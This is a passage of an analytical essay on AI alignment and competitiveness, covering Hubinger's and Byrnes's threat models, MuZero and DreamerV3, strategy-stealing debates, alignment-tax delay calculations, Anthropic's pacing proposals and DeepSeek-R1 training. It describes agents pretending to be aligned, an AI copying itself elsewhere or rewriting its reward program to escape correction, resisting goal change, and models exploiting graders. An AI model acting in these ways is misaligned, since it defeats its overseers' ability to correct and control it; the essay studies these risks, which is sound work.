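Hubinger drew a similar lesson after moving to the AI company Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he recalls that in early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. By November 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because pretrained models still acted as predictors even after growing much larger. He thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning mostly brings out a character that the network has already learned from its training text. That character may be a patient, well-informed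 assistant or something less pleasant, and Hubinger attributes most of the inner misalignment that developers have met in practice to the less pleasant characters.

The view that language models replaced the planner therefore explains the years from 2020 to 2023 rather well. It explains how systems could become so general without learning to plan in a simulated world, and how developers could change the systems' behaviour with modest amounts of feedback. It also explains why competition didn't push developers to leave the feedback out. Customers wanted a model that did as they asked, so a company that skipped the tuning would have had a worse product, even if tuning lowered scores on particular tests. In these years, the system that aligned AI had to match already included part of the work of alignment.

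The view is weaker as a criticism of Christiano's choice. He wanted safe designs to match the best system anyone could make, and the success of language models shows only which method was working best at the time. In 2019 he doubted that learning from existing text and demonstrations would be enough to stay competitive, and even ChatGPT needed some reinforcement learning as well.

Since 2024 developers have added far more reinforcement learning, much of which rewards models for the results of their work. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) lists this among the main changes since 2022. Hubinger's greatest fear is that enough training of this kind on long real-world tasks will produce agents that pursue long-term goals and pretend to be aligned. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this at 20–25%. In late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training but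 were clearly moving towards it. If he is right about its effects, starting from a language model only postpones Kokotajlo's dilemma, because the agent with the wrong goals appears during the second stage of training instead of the first.

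## The case that planning agents are still the system to be matched

Hubinger's worry assumes that the most capable AI will still start out as a text predictor. Some researchers instead expect text predictors to give way to agents that learn by acting, build a world model from what they observe, and use it to plan. If they are right, the leading system will resemble the 2018 benchmark, and a safe design that can match only language models will fall behind.

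### Byrnes's brain-like agent

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked out this view in the most detail. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he assumed that AGI would have three learned parts: a world model, a value function and a planner that relies on both. A separate program would calculate the reward, which would gradually adjust the value function.

Byrnes expected this design mainly because researchers were already building simpler systems of the same type and because he thinks the human brain works in roughly this way. If he is right about the brain, we already know that the design can produce general intelligence, and neuroscientists may discover it even if AI researchers don't.

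| | Christiano's benchmark | Byrnes's design |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Learned, predicts observations | Learned, keeps acquiring new concepts |
| How it chooses an action | Searches through predicted futures | Makes plans and predicts their results |
| Source of reward | A network that predicts people's ratings of a future | Whatever program the developers write |

Byrnes expected developers to put something simple in the reward program, such as "get correct answers on these math problems", because far more people work on learning algorithms than on rewards. Unlike Christiano's argument, his also depends on the system continuing to learn while in use. For example, if the system is trying to invent a better microscope and finds that a smaller laser would make it possible, its value function has to start treating the smaller laser as worth pursuing too.

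The reward program can score only what reaches it, perhaps a camera image or the press of a button. The value function scores ideas in the world model, including ideas the reward program couldn't recognise, such as rewriting the reward program. Byrnes first concluded that the two functions must be misaligned because they take different inputs. In the comments on *My AGI Threat Model*, a reader objected that a value function isn't supposed to equal the reward. Leaving out discounting, it should satisfy

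V(s) = max [r(s, a) + V(s′)],

where s is the current situation, s′ the one that follows action a, and the maximum is over all available actions. The greenhouse computer's choice at six o'clock followed this rule. Byrnes accepted the correction. His worry survives it, because a value function can satisfy this equation in every situation the system has met and still be badly wrong about something it has never tried. For example, a system that loses reward whenever people catch it lying may learn to dislike lying or to dislike getting caught.

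In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes grants that learning during use corrects many such errors, because the reward arrives soon after the system acts. But the correction comes too late if the system has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward program. The system may also avoid experiences that would change what it wants, just as people refuse an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted.

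### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero's success left open whether a learned model could be good enough to plan with. DeepMind's MuZero (2019), which Byrnes cites as a forerunner of his design, showed that it could in games. One of its networks compresses recent observations into a list of numbers. Another takes the list and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next list. A third estimates from any list which actions are promising and how much reward is still to come. MuZero then runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's, but moves from one predicted list to the next instead of applying the game's rules.

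In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played, feeds the actual moves into its model, and compares the predictions with what happened. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, training reduces

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error),

summed over the starting position and the next five steps. The policy error measures how far the network's preferences differ from the choices that the search made. Nothing requires the lists to resemble the board or the screen, so they need to hold only what helps with these predictions.

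MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was about 20 times as far above random play as a human tester's. But its model represents future states as lists of numbers, which would be of little use to Christiano's raters, who need to see what a plan leads to. A developer who built the benchmark on this model would first have to turn the lists into something people can understand, which would probably add to the work of human oversight.

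DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, trains its policy on 15-step sequences generated by a world model, which learns to predict compressed observations and rewards. When DreamerV3 acts, the policy chooses actions directly, without a search. It outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first program to learn to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

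The survey *World Models* explains that planning with a model can work better than a learned policy, but requires too much computation over long horizons. Practicing inside the model reduces the amount of real experience a policy needs, but the policy may learn the model's mistakes. The greenhouse computer that needed a thousand real nights could do most of its practice inside a model, but if the model wrongly predicted that the fan warms the back rows, the computer would learn to rely on the fan.

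The survey traces this work up to DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D environments in real time. A more convincing simulation doesn't necessarily make plans safer. Khattar and colleagues found that searching with a faulty simulator did little to make robot arms safer, and those arms planned only short movements. The benchmark would have to plan over months in the open world to be as dangerous as Christiano feared, and success in games is weak evidence that it could.

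### The era of experience

David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will soon take that step. They think imitating people can produce competence in many areas but probably not superhuman ability in the most important ones. High-quality human data is running out, and it can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent that learns by acting produces its own data, which can become more useful as the agent improves.

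Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, and generated another hundred million by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that learning from experience can go far beyond human data where a computer can check every answer, but much weaker evidence about running a company, where results may take years and have many causes.

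Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or heart rate for a fitness coach. Similarly, a person who has eaten a cake can give better feedback than an expert who has only read the recipe. If an expert judges an action before anyone sees its effects, the agent can't discover strategies the expert undervalues, a limit Silver and Sutton call an "impenetrable ceiling".

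Christiano's raters are somewhere in between. They judge a predicted result, so they can reward a recipe they don't understand if the people in the prediction enjoy the cake. This partly avoids the ceiling, but only if the prediction is accurate and shows what matters. The objection is more serious for approval-based training, in which an overseer has to recognise a good action in advance.

Silver and Sutton also sketch how people might keep control of such an agent. A neural network would turn the user's goal into a reward by combining measurements. If the user asked to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust how it combines these measurements based on the user's reported satisfaction. The agent could use a world model to predict how recommending a gym would affect the measurements, and plan accordingly.

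This design comes close to the 2018 benchmark, with a learned world model, a learned reward function and planning. It also has a similar weakness, because a user who is satisfied with a false report will train the network to reward false reports. One difference is that a language model could propose actions or simulate their results inside the planner, so developers wouldn't have to discard their language models if planning agents arrived.

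### Why safety results might not carry over

Byrnes argues that language models are comparatively safe because most of their abilities come from imitation. A model that learns to write what people write picks up their habits and kindness along with their skills. A planner that watches a grower rescue a frozen seedling learns what growers do and what happens to seedlings, but it has no reason to rescue one itself unless it expects doing so to lead to something it already values.

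In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes compares imitation and reinforcement learning by how much each raises the chance of success. A stage of training that raises the chance from p to q contributes log₂(q/p) bits. Suppose an untrained network has a 1 in 10^100 chance of solving a problem, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10.

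These figures are invented, and one commenter pointed out that some bits matter far more than others. Knowing a bakery's best-known pastry takes bits but has almost no bearing on safety, while a model's goals might take very few. Byrnes largely agreed. The calculation therefore supports his account of where language models get their abilities, but can't show how much reinforcement learning it takes to change their goals. He notes that the comparatively small amount used so far has already produced obvious cases of ruthless goal-seeking, which he considers a bad sign for models trained with more.

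If planners get their abilities from reward instead of imitation, a language model's good behaviour is weak evidence that they will behave well. Some safety methods may also reduce capability much more in planners. Developers who tune a language model on human feedback often penalise it for moving too far from the pretrained model. This sacrifices little, because the pretrained model is already capable and too much optimisation can reduce its output to nonsense. A planner trained from scratch needs strong optimisation to become capable, so the same penalty would prevent it from gaining the abilities developers want. Byrnes therefore expects a high alignment tax.

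Byrnes also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise planners without much extra work. Suppose a planner has spent six months learning how to run a new company, and a weaker system checks one decision in a thousand. The checker doesn't know what the planner has learned, so it may have to redo most of the project to judge a single decision, which could roughly double the total work. Iterated amplification has the same problem if the overseer can't catch up with what the planner has learned.

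### Do long tasks need a separate planner?

As of 2026, language-model agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They generally work by writing out their reasoning, acting and reading the results, without a separate world model or tree search. This is the strongest reason to doubt that developers need anything like the benchmark.

A calculation by Byrnes helps explain how these agents complete long tasks. If a problem takes 20 correct steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds about once in 10^20 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes argues from this that training may only make existing methods more reliable. Either way, the customer gets a system that can finish jobs it would almost never have finished before.

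In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes raises the bar to founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. People can do this because they keep learning for years and discard ideas that turn out to be wrong. He thinks language models accumulate knowledge only during training and, to a limited extent, in the text they are currently working with. A commenter on his 2021 essay had already suggested that training on enough varied data would teach a model to learn from that text without changing the network during use.

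Byrnes believes that a simpler and much more powerful learning method has yet to be discovered, and cites the human brain as proof that one exists. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system with it, and that tens of thousands of groups could eventually train a superintelligent one. If so, governments could hardly stop careless developers, and a safe design would have to be very cheap to compete. He expected the method to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years, and to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years.

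A commenter on the essay argues that early versions would be weaker, need far more computation, and probably be combined with language models. Developers could add imitation to a brain-like system even if the brain makes little use of it. The commenter estimates that an AlphaZero-like program needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. A gradual transition seems more likely than a sudden replacement, since companies have good reason to use what they already have. It would also give researchers some time to test safety methods on weaker planners.

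Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) adds that companies have little reason to risk a new approach while larger language models keep producing better results. It also warns against assuming that a new approach must be far off. It uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, under which something that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. This is only a rough guide because the rule ignores everything specific to AI, but the chance is high enough that a safe design should be able to match more than today's language models.

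In 2026, Byrnes was still confident that language models would never be able to work things out over long periods as people do. By then they had produced new results on well-known mathematical problems, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. Byrnes argued that these results built on concepts people had already developed, whereas AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human chess knowledge without learning from human games. But he admits that he finds it hard to predict concretely what this limit will prevent future language models from doing.

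## Whether aligned systems need to match the benchmark at all

A safe design that falls somewhat short of the planner, or of whatever language models become, may still be useful. Christiano originally argued for competitiveness because careless developers would otherwise pull ahead and because researchers can more easily check whether a design meets a strict standard. These reasons don't establish how large a shortfall people could accept.

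### Stealing the strategy

In the board game Hex, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could place a stone anywhere, which never hurts, and then use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't require knowing what the strategy would be.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies a looser version of this idea to competition between people and AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much *flexible influence*. Flexible influence includes money, computers, political power and anything else that is useful for many goals. For example, an AI that wants every screen on Earth to show red tomatoes might begin by buying power stations. An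 AI that works for the growers can do the same, and the growers can decide later how to use the electricity.

The assumption fills a gap in an argument by Jessica Taylor, a researcher who had worked at MIRI. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and each group copies the AI's strategy. None of the 100 competitors has an advantage over any other, so people can expect to keep 99% of the influence. They might do better by working together to shut the AI down. The 99% is an average, so if the competition ends with a single winner, the AI has a 1% chance of taking everything.

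The argument for parity shows that it would be enough for each group to have an AI as good at gaining influence as the unaligned one, but not that anything less would be fatal. Suppose people start with 99% of resources, influence is proportional to resources, and an overhead of 2 halves what people's resources can achieve. Their share of influence then falls from 99% to 98%. With an overhead of 10, it is still 91%.

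A handicap that compounds is much worse than one that doesn't. If the AI starts with 1% of the resources and doubles them every year, while people increase theirs by only half, it catches up in 16 years and has 99% after 32. So people who start with most of the resources can withstand a large one-time loss, but not a small permanent disadvantage in growth.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai pointed out that strategy stealing is a sensible aim only if flexible influence would get people most of what they really want and making the strategy-stealing assumption true isn't too hard. Otherwise, he said, it might be better to get far enough ahead to prevent unaligned AI, or to persuade governments to coordinate. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for arguments about particular alignment schemes, and would welcome a better name for the research goal.

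Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about how much an unaligned AI would gain from being more patient than people. Such an AI may care only about the distant future, while people want to spend some of their resources now. Christiano thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai called that "too glib", because people might later wish they had cared more about the long term, and even a single loss could deprive them of much of what the future might have held.

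How much this matters depends on how much people spend. If they spend half of their 99% and the AI invests all of its 1%, they still have 98% of what is invested. If they spend all but a hundredth of their 99%, their share falls to about half. Christiano agreed that people might fail to understand or care about the long-term future. He was particularly concerned that they might be tempted to put an unaligned AI in charge of what they own.

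Wei Dai's deeper objection concerned *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct and control it. An AI that defers to people's short-term wishes will repeat their mistakes, so it will do worse than an AI that understands what they ultimately want and plans for that. For example, people may fail to understand a subtle strategy, and then they can hardly steal it.

Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something closer to making money and ensuring that the owner stays in control of the company and its profits, not something like "start a car company". Wei Dai found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier writing, in which the AI learns preferences such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano seemed to rely on narrow preferences when arguing that the AI was safe, and on broad ones when arguing that it was competitive.

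According to Christiano, the narrow preferences belonged to a single distillation step in iterated amplification. The AI that people use would learn from an even smarter one, whose judgments of what is worth owning would reflect everything unaligned AIs know about it. He also meant what people would prefer on reflection, since users often can't tell whether they are in control. Another commenter listed six ways a preference could be "short" or "long", and Christiano said he meant two of them. The preference concerns the near future and is about the AI's next action instead of some open-ended goal.

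This makes Christiano's position consistent, but it depends heavily on amplification, which has to let the overseers draw on everything that unaligned AIs know about gaining influence. His work on inaccessible information a year later gave reasons to think it couldn't.

### Settling for less

Taylor had earlier traced Christiano's disagreement with MIRI to different intuitions about research. MIRI's researchers thought that people who are confused about intelligence are usually missing some simple principle, and that if they build an AI without finding it, they have no good explanation of why the AI should be aligned. Christiano thought that most technical problems are either solvable or impossible for a good reason. He wanted to demand a fully competitive solution until someone found the reason it couldn't exist, which would show which part of the demand to relax.

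Taylor also gave a practical argument for matching the benchmark. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are unlikely to invent more capable methods than everyone else, so they need a way to make other people's methods safe. Taylor was somewhat optimistic about this, but saw that it might fail because it may be far easier to find one good AI system than to find a way to turn *any* powerful unaligned system into an equally powerful aligned one.

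MIRI was more willing than Christiano to accept a single system with limited abilities. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, success for MIRI meant guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligent systems in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them. One participant in the discussion of Taylor's account planned to build the least capable AI that could stabilise the situation, use it to gain a lot of time, and only then decide what to do with the future.

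A system that can do only a few things may be enough if it can stop others from building something worse, but it has to be ready before they build it. Wei Dai said in the same discussion that Christiano was trying to match unaligned AI, while MIRI was trying to beat it.

Christiano didn't think a failure to reach exact parity would be a disaster either. In the AI Impacts interview, he said that if he were told no method could make AI safe at every level of sophistication, he would want to know how large the gap was, since people might still be able to align AI almost all the time. If the gap was huge, he saw a reasonable chance that people would choose not to build something that would destroy what they value. He thought a clear argument that the problem was hard would make this more likely.

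### Many small costs

Wei Dai was more pessimistic than both Christiano and MIRI about matching unaligned AI. He argued that an aligned system probably has to be more complicated, which makes it harder to design, program, maintain and protect. For example, attackers can deceive the person controlling an AI, whereas an AI that only maximizes paperclips has a simple goal to protect. Developers also have to keep the aligned system aligned each time they improve it.

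If Wei Dai is right, the search for a fundamental obstruction could go on indefinitely. Efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible programs, so no proof can rule them out. People would need more time and money to find one, for many messy reasons that no theorem would capture. Wei Dai wanted others to look for ways of reducing the danger that don't depend on a competitive aligned AI, but didn't conclude that Christiano or MIRI should stop.

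One thought experiment from the discussion suggests that alignment could, at least in principle, make an AI only slightly less competitive. An AI puts some people in a secure place with food and housing. It then acquires as much power as it can while keeping them safe, and after 100 years it asks them what to do next. Until then it needs no theory of human values, so it can compete much as the paperclip AI would.

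Wei Dai objected that the people would be much harder to defend than the AI. The AI can copy itself, spread across different kinds of hardware and move away from an attack, whereas an attacker has to reach the people only once. Christiano thought guarding the people was no harder than guarding the AI's hardware, since nobody had to pass them any messages. Once an AI could run them as software, it could protect them in the same ways it protects itself. He didn't see why the losses before then should be large, though he didn't estimate how long that period would last.

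Human values might also be a handicap in bargaining. Suppose two equally powerful AIs agree to merge, take control of 100 units of resources and flip a coin for them, with the loser keeping 1 unit. An AI that values every unit equally does as well on average as it would with an even split. But if an AI's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, the coin flip is as bad for it as a guaranteed 10 units, because the square root of 100 × 1 is 10. Wei Dai feared that this second kind of AI would either accept bad terms or be left out of powerful coalitions. Christiano replied that a rival willing to gamble could keep making risky bets until it had lost everything or could win a war, so the outcome without a deal might be a coin flip anyway.

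### An uncompetitive solution first

In 2019, while discussing the magic optimisation box, Wei Dai proposed that researchers start with an aligned AI that needn't be competitive. It could use far more training data than the benchmark, or call the box many more times. If researchers couldn't build even that, a competitive version would almost certainly be out of reach. It would also be useful to learn that nobody could tell whether a proposed design was aligned.

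Christiano asked what would then count as a solution, giving the example of imitating a human and running the imitation very fast. Wei Dai guessed that this shouldn't count, because the imitation might have selfish goals, and suggested keeping Christiano's specification without the parts about competitiveness. Christiano thought this was worth working out but doubted that the difficulties would be very similar. He saw the box as a way to narrow the search or make an impossibility proof easier, and he would probably allow at most a polynomial slowdown.

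Wei Dai's proposal seems the better test of whether people understand alignment at all, while the benchmark is better for testing whether anyone would use the result. A researcher could sensibly start with the easier problem, as long as no one treats success there as a solution to the harder one.

### From extra cost to delay

A developer who can't match the benchmark today may be able to match it later. Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* distinguishes two ways safety can be competitive. It is *resource-competitive* if a safe system costs about as much as an equally powerful unsafe one, and *date-competitive* if people can build the safe system about as soon. People might know how to build powerful safe systems but have to pay much more for them. Or they might go through a dangerous period when only unsafe systems are possible, then learn to build safe ones at about the same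 price.

When computing resources are growing quickly, a higher cost also means a later date. *Effective compute* is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose the largest affordable training run grows g-fold a year in effective compute, and a safe system needs k times as much as an unsafe one of equal ability. The developer can afford the safe system after t years, when gᵗ = k, so

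t = ln k / ln g.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, not counting better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which adds almost another factor of three a year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year.

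| Overhead k | Delay if g = 4 | Delay if g = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25 days | 14 days |
| 2 | 6 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months |

The rate may now be higher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI systems (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026).

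The calculation assumes that both developers have the same budget, that ability depends only on effective compute, and that k stays the same as systems grow. If k falls towards 1, as in Christiano's 2017 test, the delay disappears. If the slowdown is polynomial, the delay grows. Suppose an unsafe system takes 10²⁷ operations to train, and a safe one takes that number to the power of 1.1, or about 500 times as many. With g = 4, the delay is about four and a half years, which no company in a close race could accept, and each further year of progress adds another five weeks.

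The calculation also assumes that the safe method already exists. If researchers discover it d years after the unsafe one, and the developer can't prepare in the meantime, the total delay is roughly d plus ln k / ln g. A method that adds no computation but arrives two years late is further behind than one that is available immediately but needs ten times as much computation. This is a good reason for Kokotajlo to worry more about dates than about resources.

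Even a constant delay can become more dangerous. With g = 4, a developer six months behind has half the leader's effective compute. If AI-assisted research raises the leader's g to 8 first, then six months later the leader will be ahead by a factor of 2.8, and the capability gap will have grown even though the follower is still six months behind. If the safe system also takes more computation to run, customers will keep paying for the extra computation after training has caught up.

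### How much delay a developer can afford

Suppose one leading developer accepts an overhead of 2 while its rivals accept none. It falls six months behind them if g = 4, and a little over three months behind if g = 12. With an overhead of 1.1, it falls less than a month behind in either case.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). With g = 4, a 17% overhead would cause a six-week delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a leading developer could probably accept a 10% overhead on its own, but a doubling could use up its whole lead. Amodei's remark reflects one company's judgment, and Anthropic said it would wait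 longer if necessary, but it suggests that even a developer willing to slow down regards a fairly small overhead as a real sacrifice.

### Slowing everyone down

A safe system doesn't need to match an unsafe one if nobody is allowed to build the unsafe one, or if everyone has to take the time safety requires. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

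Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. At g = 4, one year would cover a fourfold overhead and two years a sixteenfold one.

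In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

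Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Solving the formula for k gives k = gᵗ, the overhead that would use up each waiting period.

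| Period | Overhead if g = 4 | Overhead if g = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait, 14 days | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, six weeks | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| Proposed legal wait, 60 days | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Proposed legal wait, 90 days | 1.41 | 1.85 |

A proposed wait doesn't automatically offset the disadvantage of a more expensive training run. Anthropic's wait would begin after training, giving developers time to test a model and correct faults before it helps with further research. A developer whose safe method doubles the cost of training would still finish training later than its rivals and then have to wait as well.

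A rule that applied only in the United States would also give developers elsewhere a chance to catch up. It could set American developers back by as much as 90 days for one generation of models. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because people could continue the research without the new model's help. But the loss would recur with each generation that had to wait, unless other countries adopted a similar rule.

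Critics doubt the motives behind such rules as well as their effects. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In September he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and had argued for product liability rather than government approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

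Liability would narrow the gap by making unsafe systems more expensive. If a careless developer expected to pay damages worth half its development costs, an aligned system with an overhead of 1.4 would be cheaper. This could work for ordinary harms, but it would do much less to prevent a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay, or one that left nobody able to sue.

Sacks's charge is more convincing against audits and paperwork, which rich companies can more easily afford, than against a wait like Anthropic's. That wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so a similar legal rule would restrict the leader first and might help smaller companies catch up. A company could still gain from writing the definition of a frontier model, or from having its own safety practices become the legal minimum.

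Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's concern that commercial competition encourages carelessness, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to the September essay, but by December Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Until a government adopts some version of those proposals, a developer that chooses a more expensive safe design loses some of its lead because of the delay.

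## How closely the leading systems of 2026 resemble the benchmark

How much a careful developer gives up depends on what its rivals are building. Researchers have pictured the leading system as Christiano's planner, as a language model tuned on human feedback, and as Byrnes's brain-like agent. The leading companies don't publish full designs of their newest models, but developers of open models describe their training in detail, and safety reports reveal much about the closed ones.

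### From human ratings to checkable answers

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 as the standard example of tuning on human feedback. The model first learned to imitate answers people had written. People then compared the model's own answers, and a second network learned to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly.

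Developers later added a reward that is harder to game. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the model's work, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it rewarded a pretrained language model for correct final answers and for laying out its work in the requested format, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model learned to write much longer reasoning, check its steps and start again when something looked wrong. Its success rate on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

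For each question, the model wrote a group of answers. If answer i earned reward rᵢ, its *advantage* was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then made the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

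The group's average replaces a value function, so DeepSeek didn't need a separate network to estimate how well an answer was going. The method also gives the same credit to every word of a correct answer, including any mistakes that didn't affect the result.

According to Lambert, R1-Zero served mainly to produce reasoning that could start R1's full training run. R1 first imitated examples of reasoning, then trained on checkable problems, then imitated selected good answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

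### Two approaches that DeepSeek gave up

DeepSeek's report on R1 also describes an attempt to copy AlphaZero. The researchers had the model mark off steps in its reasoning, then ran a Monte Carlo tree search over those steps, guided by a value network. They trained both the model and the value network on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process. Christiano borrowed this loop for the benchmark.

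One obstacle was the number of branches. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 43,000 lines of play three moves deep. A language model that chooses among 100,000 word fragments has 10^15 possible three-fragment continuations. Most are nonsense, but the search still needs a way to exclude them. DeepSeek limited how far each branch could spread, and the search then tended to get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning.

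The other obstacle was the value network, which had to estimate whether partial reasoning was likely to succeed. DeepSeek found this network hard to train, and without a good one the search couldn't keep producing better training examples. It concluded that search could improve a trained model's answers, but that getting a model to improve itself through repeated search remained very difficult.

DeepSeek also tried a reward model that graded individual steps. In general reasoning, it's often unclear where one step ends and the next begins. Automatic grading of the steps was unreliable, and people couldn't grade enough of them. The model being trained also found ways to exploit the grader, and retraining the grader to prevent this took more resources. DeepSeek judged that the benefits didn't justify the extra computation in a large training run.

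These failures are evidence against the benchmark as a way to build the best AI of 2025, because DeepSeek tried AlphaZero's method on a general language model and found that a simpler method did better. As DeepSeek pointed out, the failures don't show that the approach can't work. DeepSeek's search was also over pieces of text, whereas the benchmark would search over predicted events in the world.

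### Longer tasks and much more computation

In 2025 and 2026, developers extended this training from single answers to long jobs. An agent might receive a faulty program and a computer, run commands for hours, and earn a reward only if the program passes its tests at the end. Lambert reports that this training now covers about a million environments and that large runs use more than 10,000 specialised chips for weeks.

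Reinforcement learning has accordingly come to use more computation relative to pretraining. For R1, it took about 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model that the company Reflection released in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many as pretraining. Lambert also reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, pretraining fell from 67% of computation in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

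A model learns less from reward than these figures suggest. Beam's run had more than 100 million attempts, and if each earned only a pass or a fail, the results would fit in about 12 megabytes. Pretraining text contains far more information. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. However, a few megabytes could be enough to change what a model aims for.

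*Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), from the small company BenchFlow, shows how training on outcomes can carry over to new tasks. BenchFlow trained an open language model on research tasks written by physicists. On another set of tasks drawn from several sciences, the trained model succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the original. The comparison is uneven, because the trained model had 24 hours per task and the original had 8. Still, when BenchFlow ran the original model itself, the trained model solved six tasks that the original didn't, five of them outside physics.

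Some developers now use reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each field, then train one final model to imitate them all. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models among the systems made this way. The final model is distilled, as in Christiano's safe design, but its teachers are models that learned to earn reward. Christiano wanted the teacher to be a person working with many copies of the model.

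### The parts compared

AlphaProof, DeepMind's proof-writing program, still uses the explicit search that DeepSeek gave up. Its network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how much of the proof remains. A tree search tries out the suggestions, while a proof checker rejects invalid steps and works out exactly what is left to prove after each valid one. For the hardest problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof also trained for two to three days on variations of each problem.

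| Part | The 2018 benchmark | AlphaProof | Language-model agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
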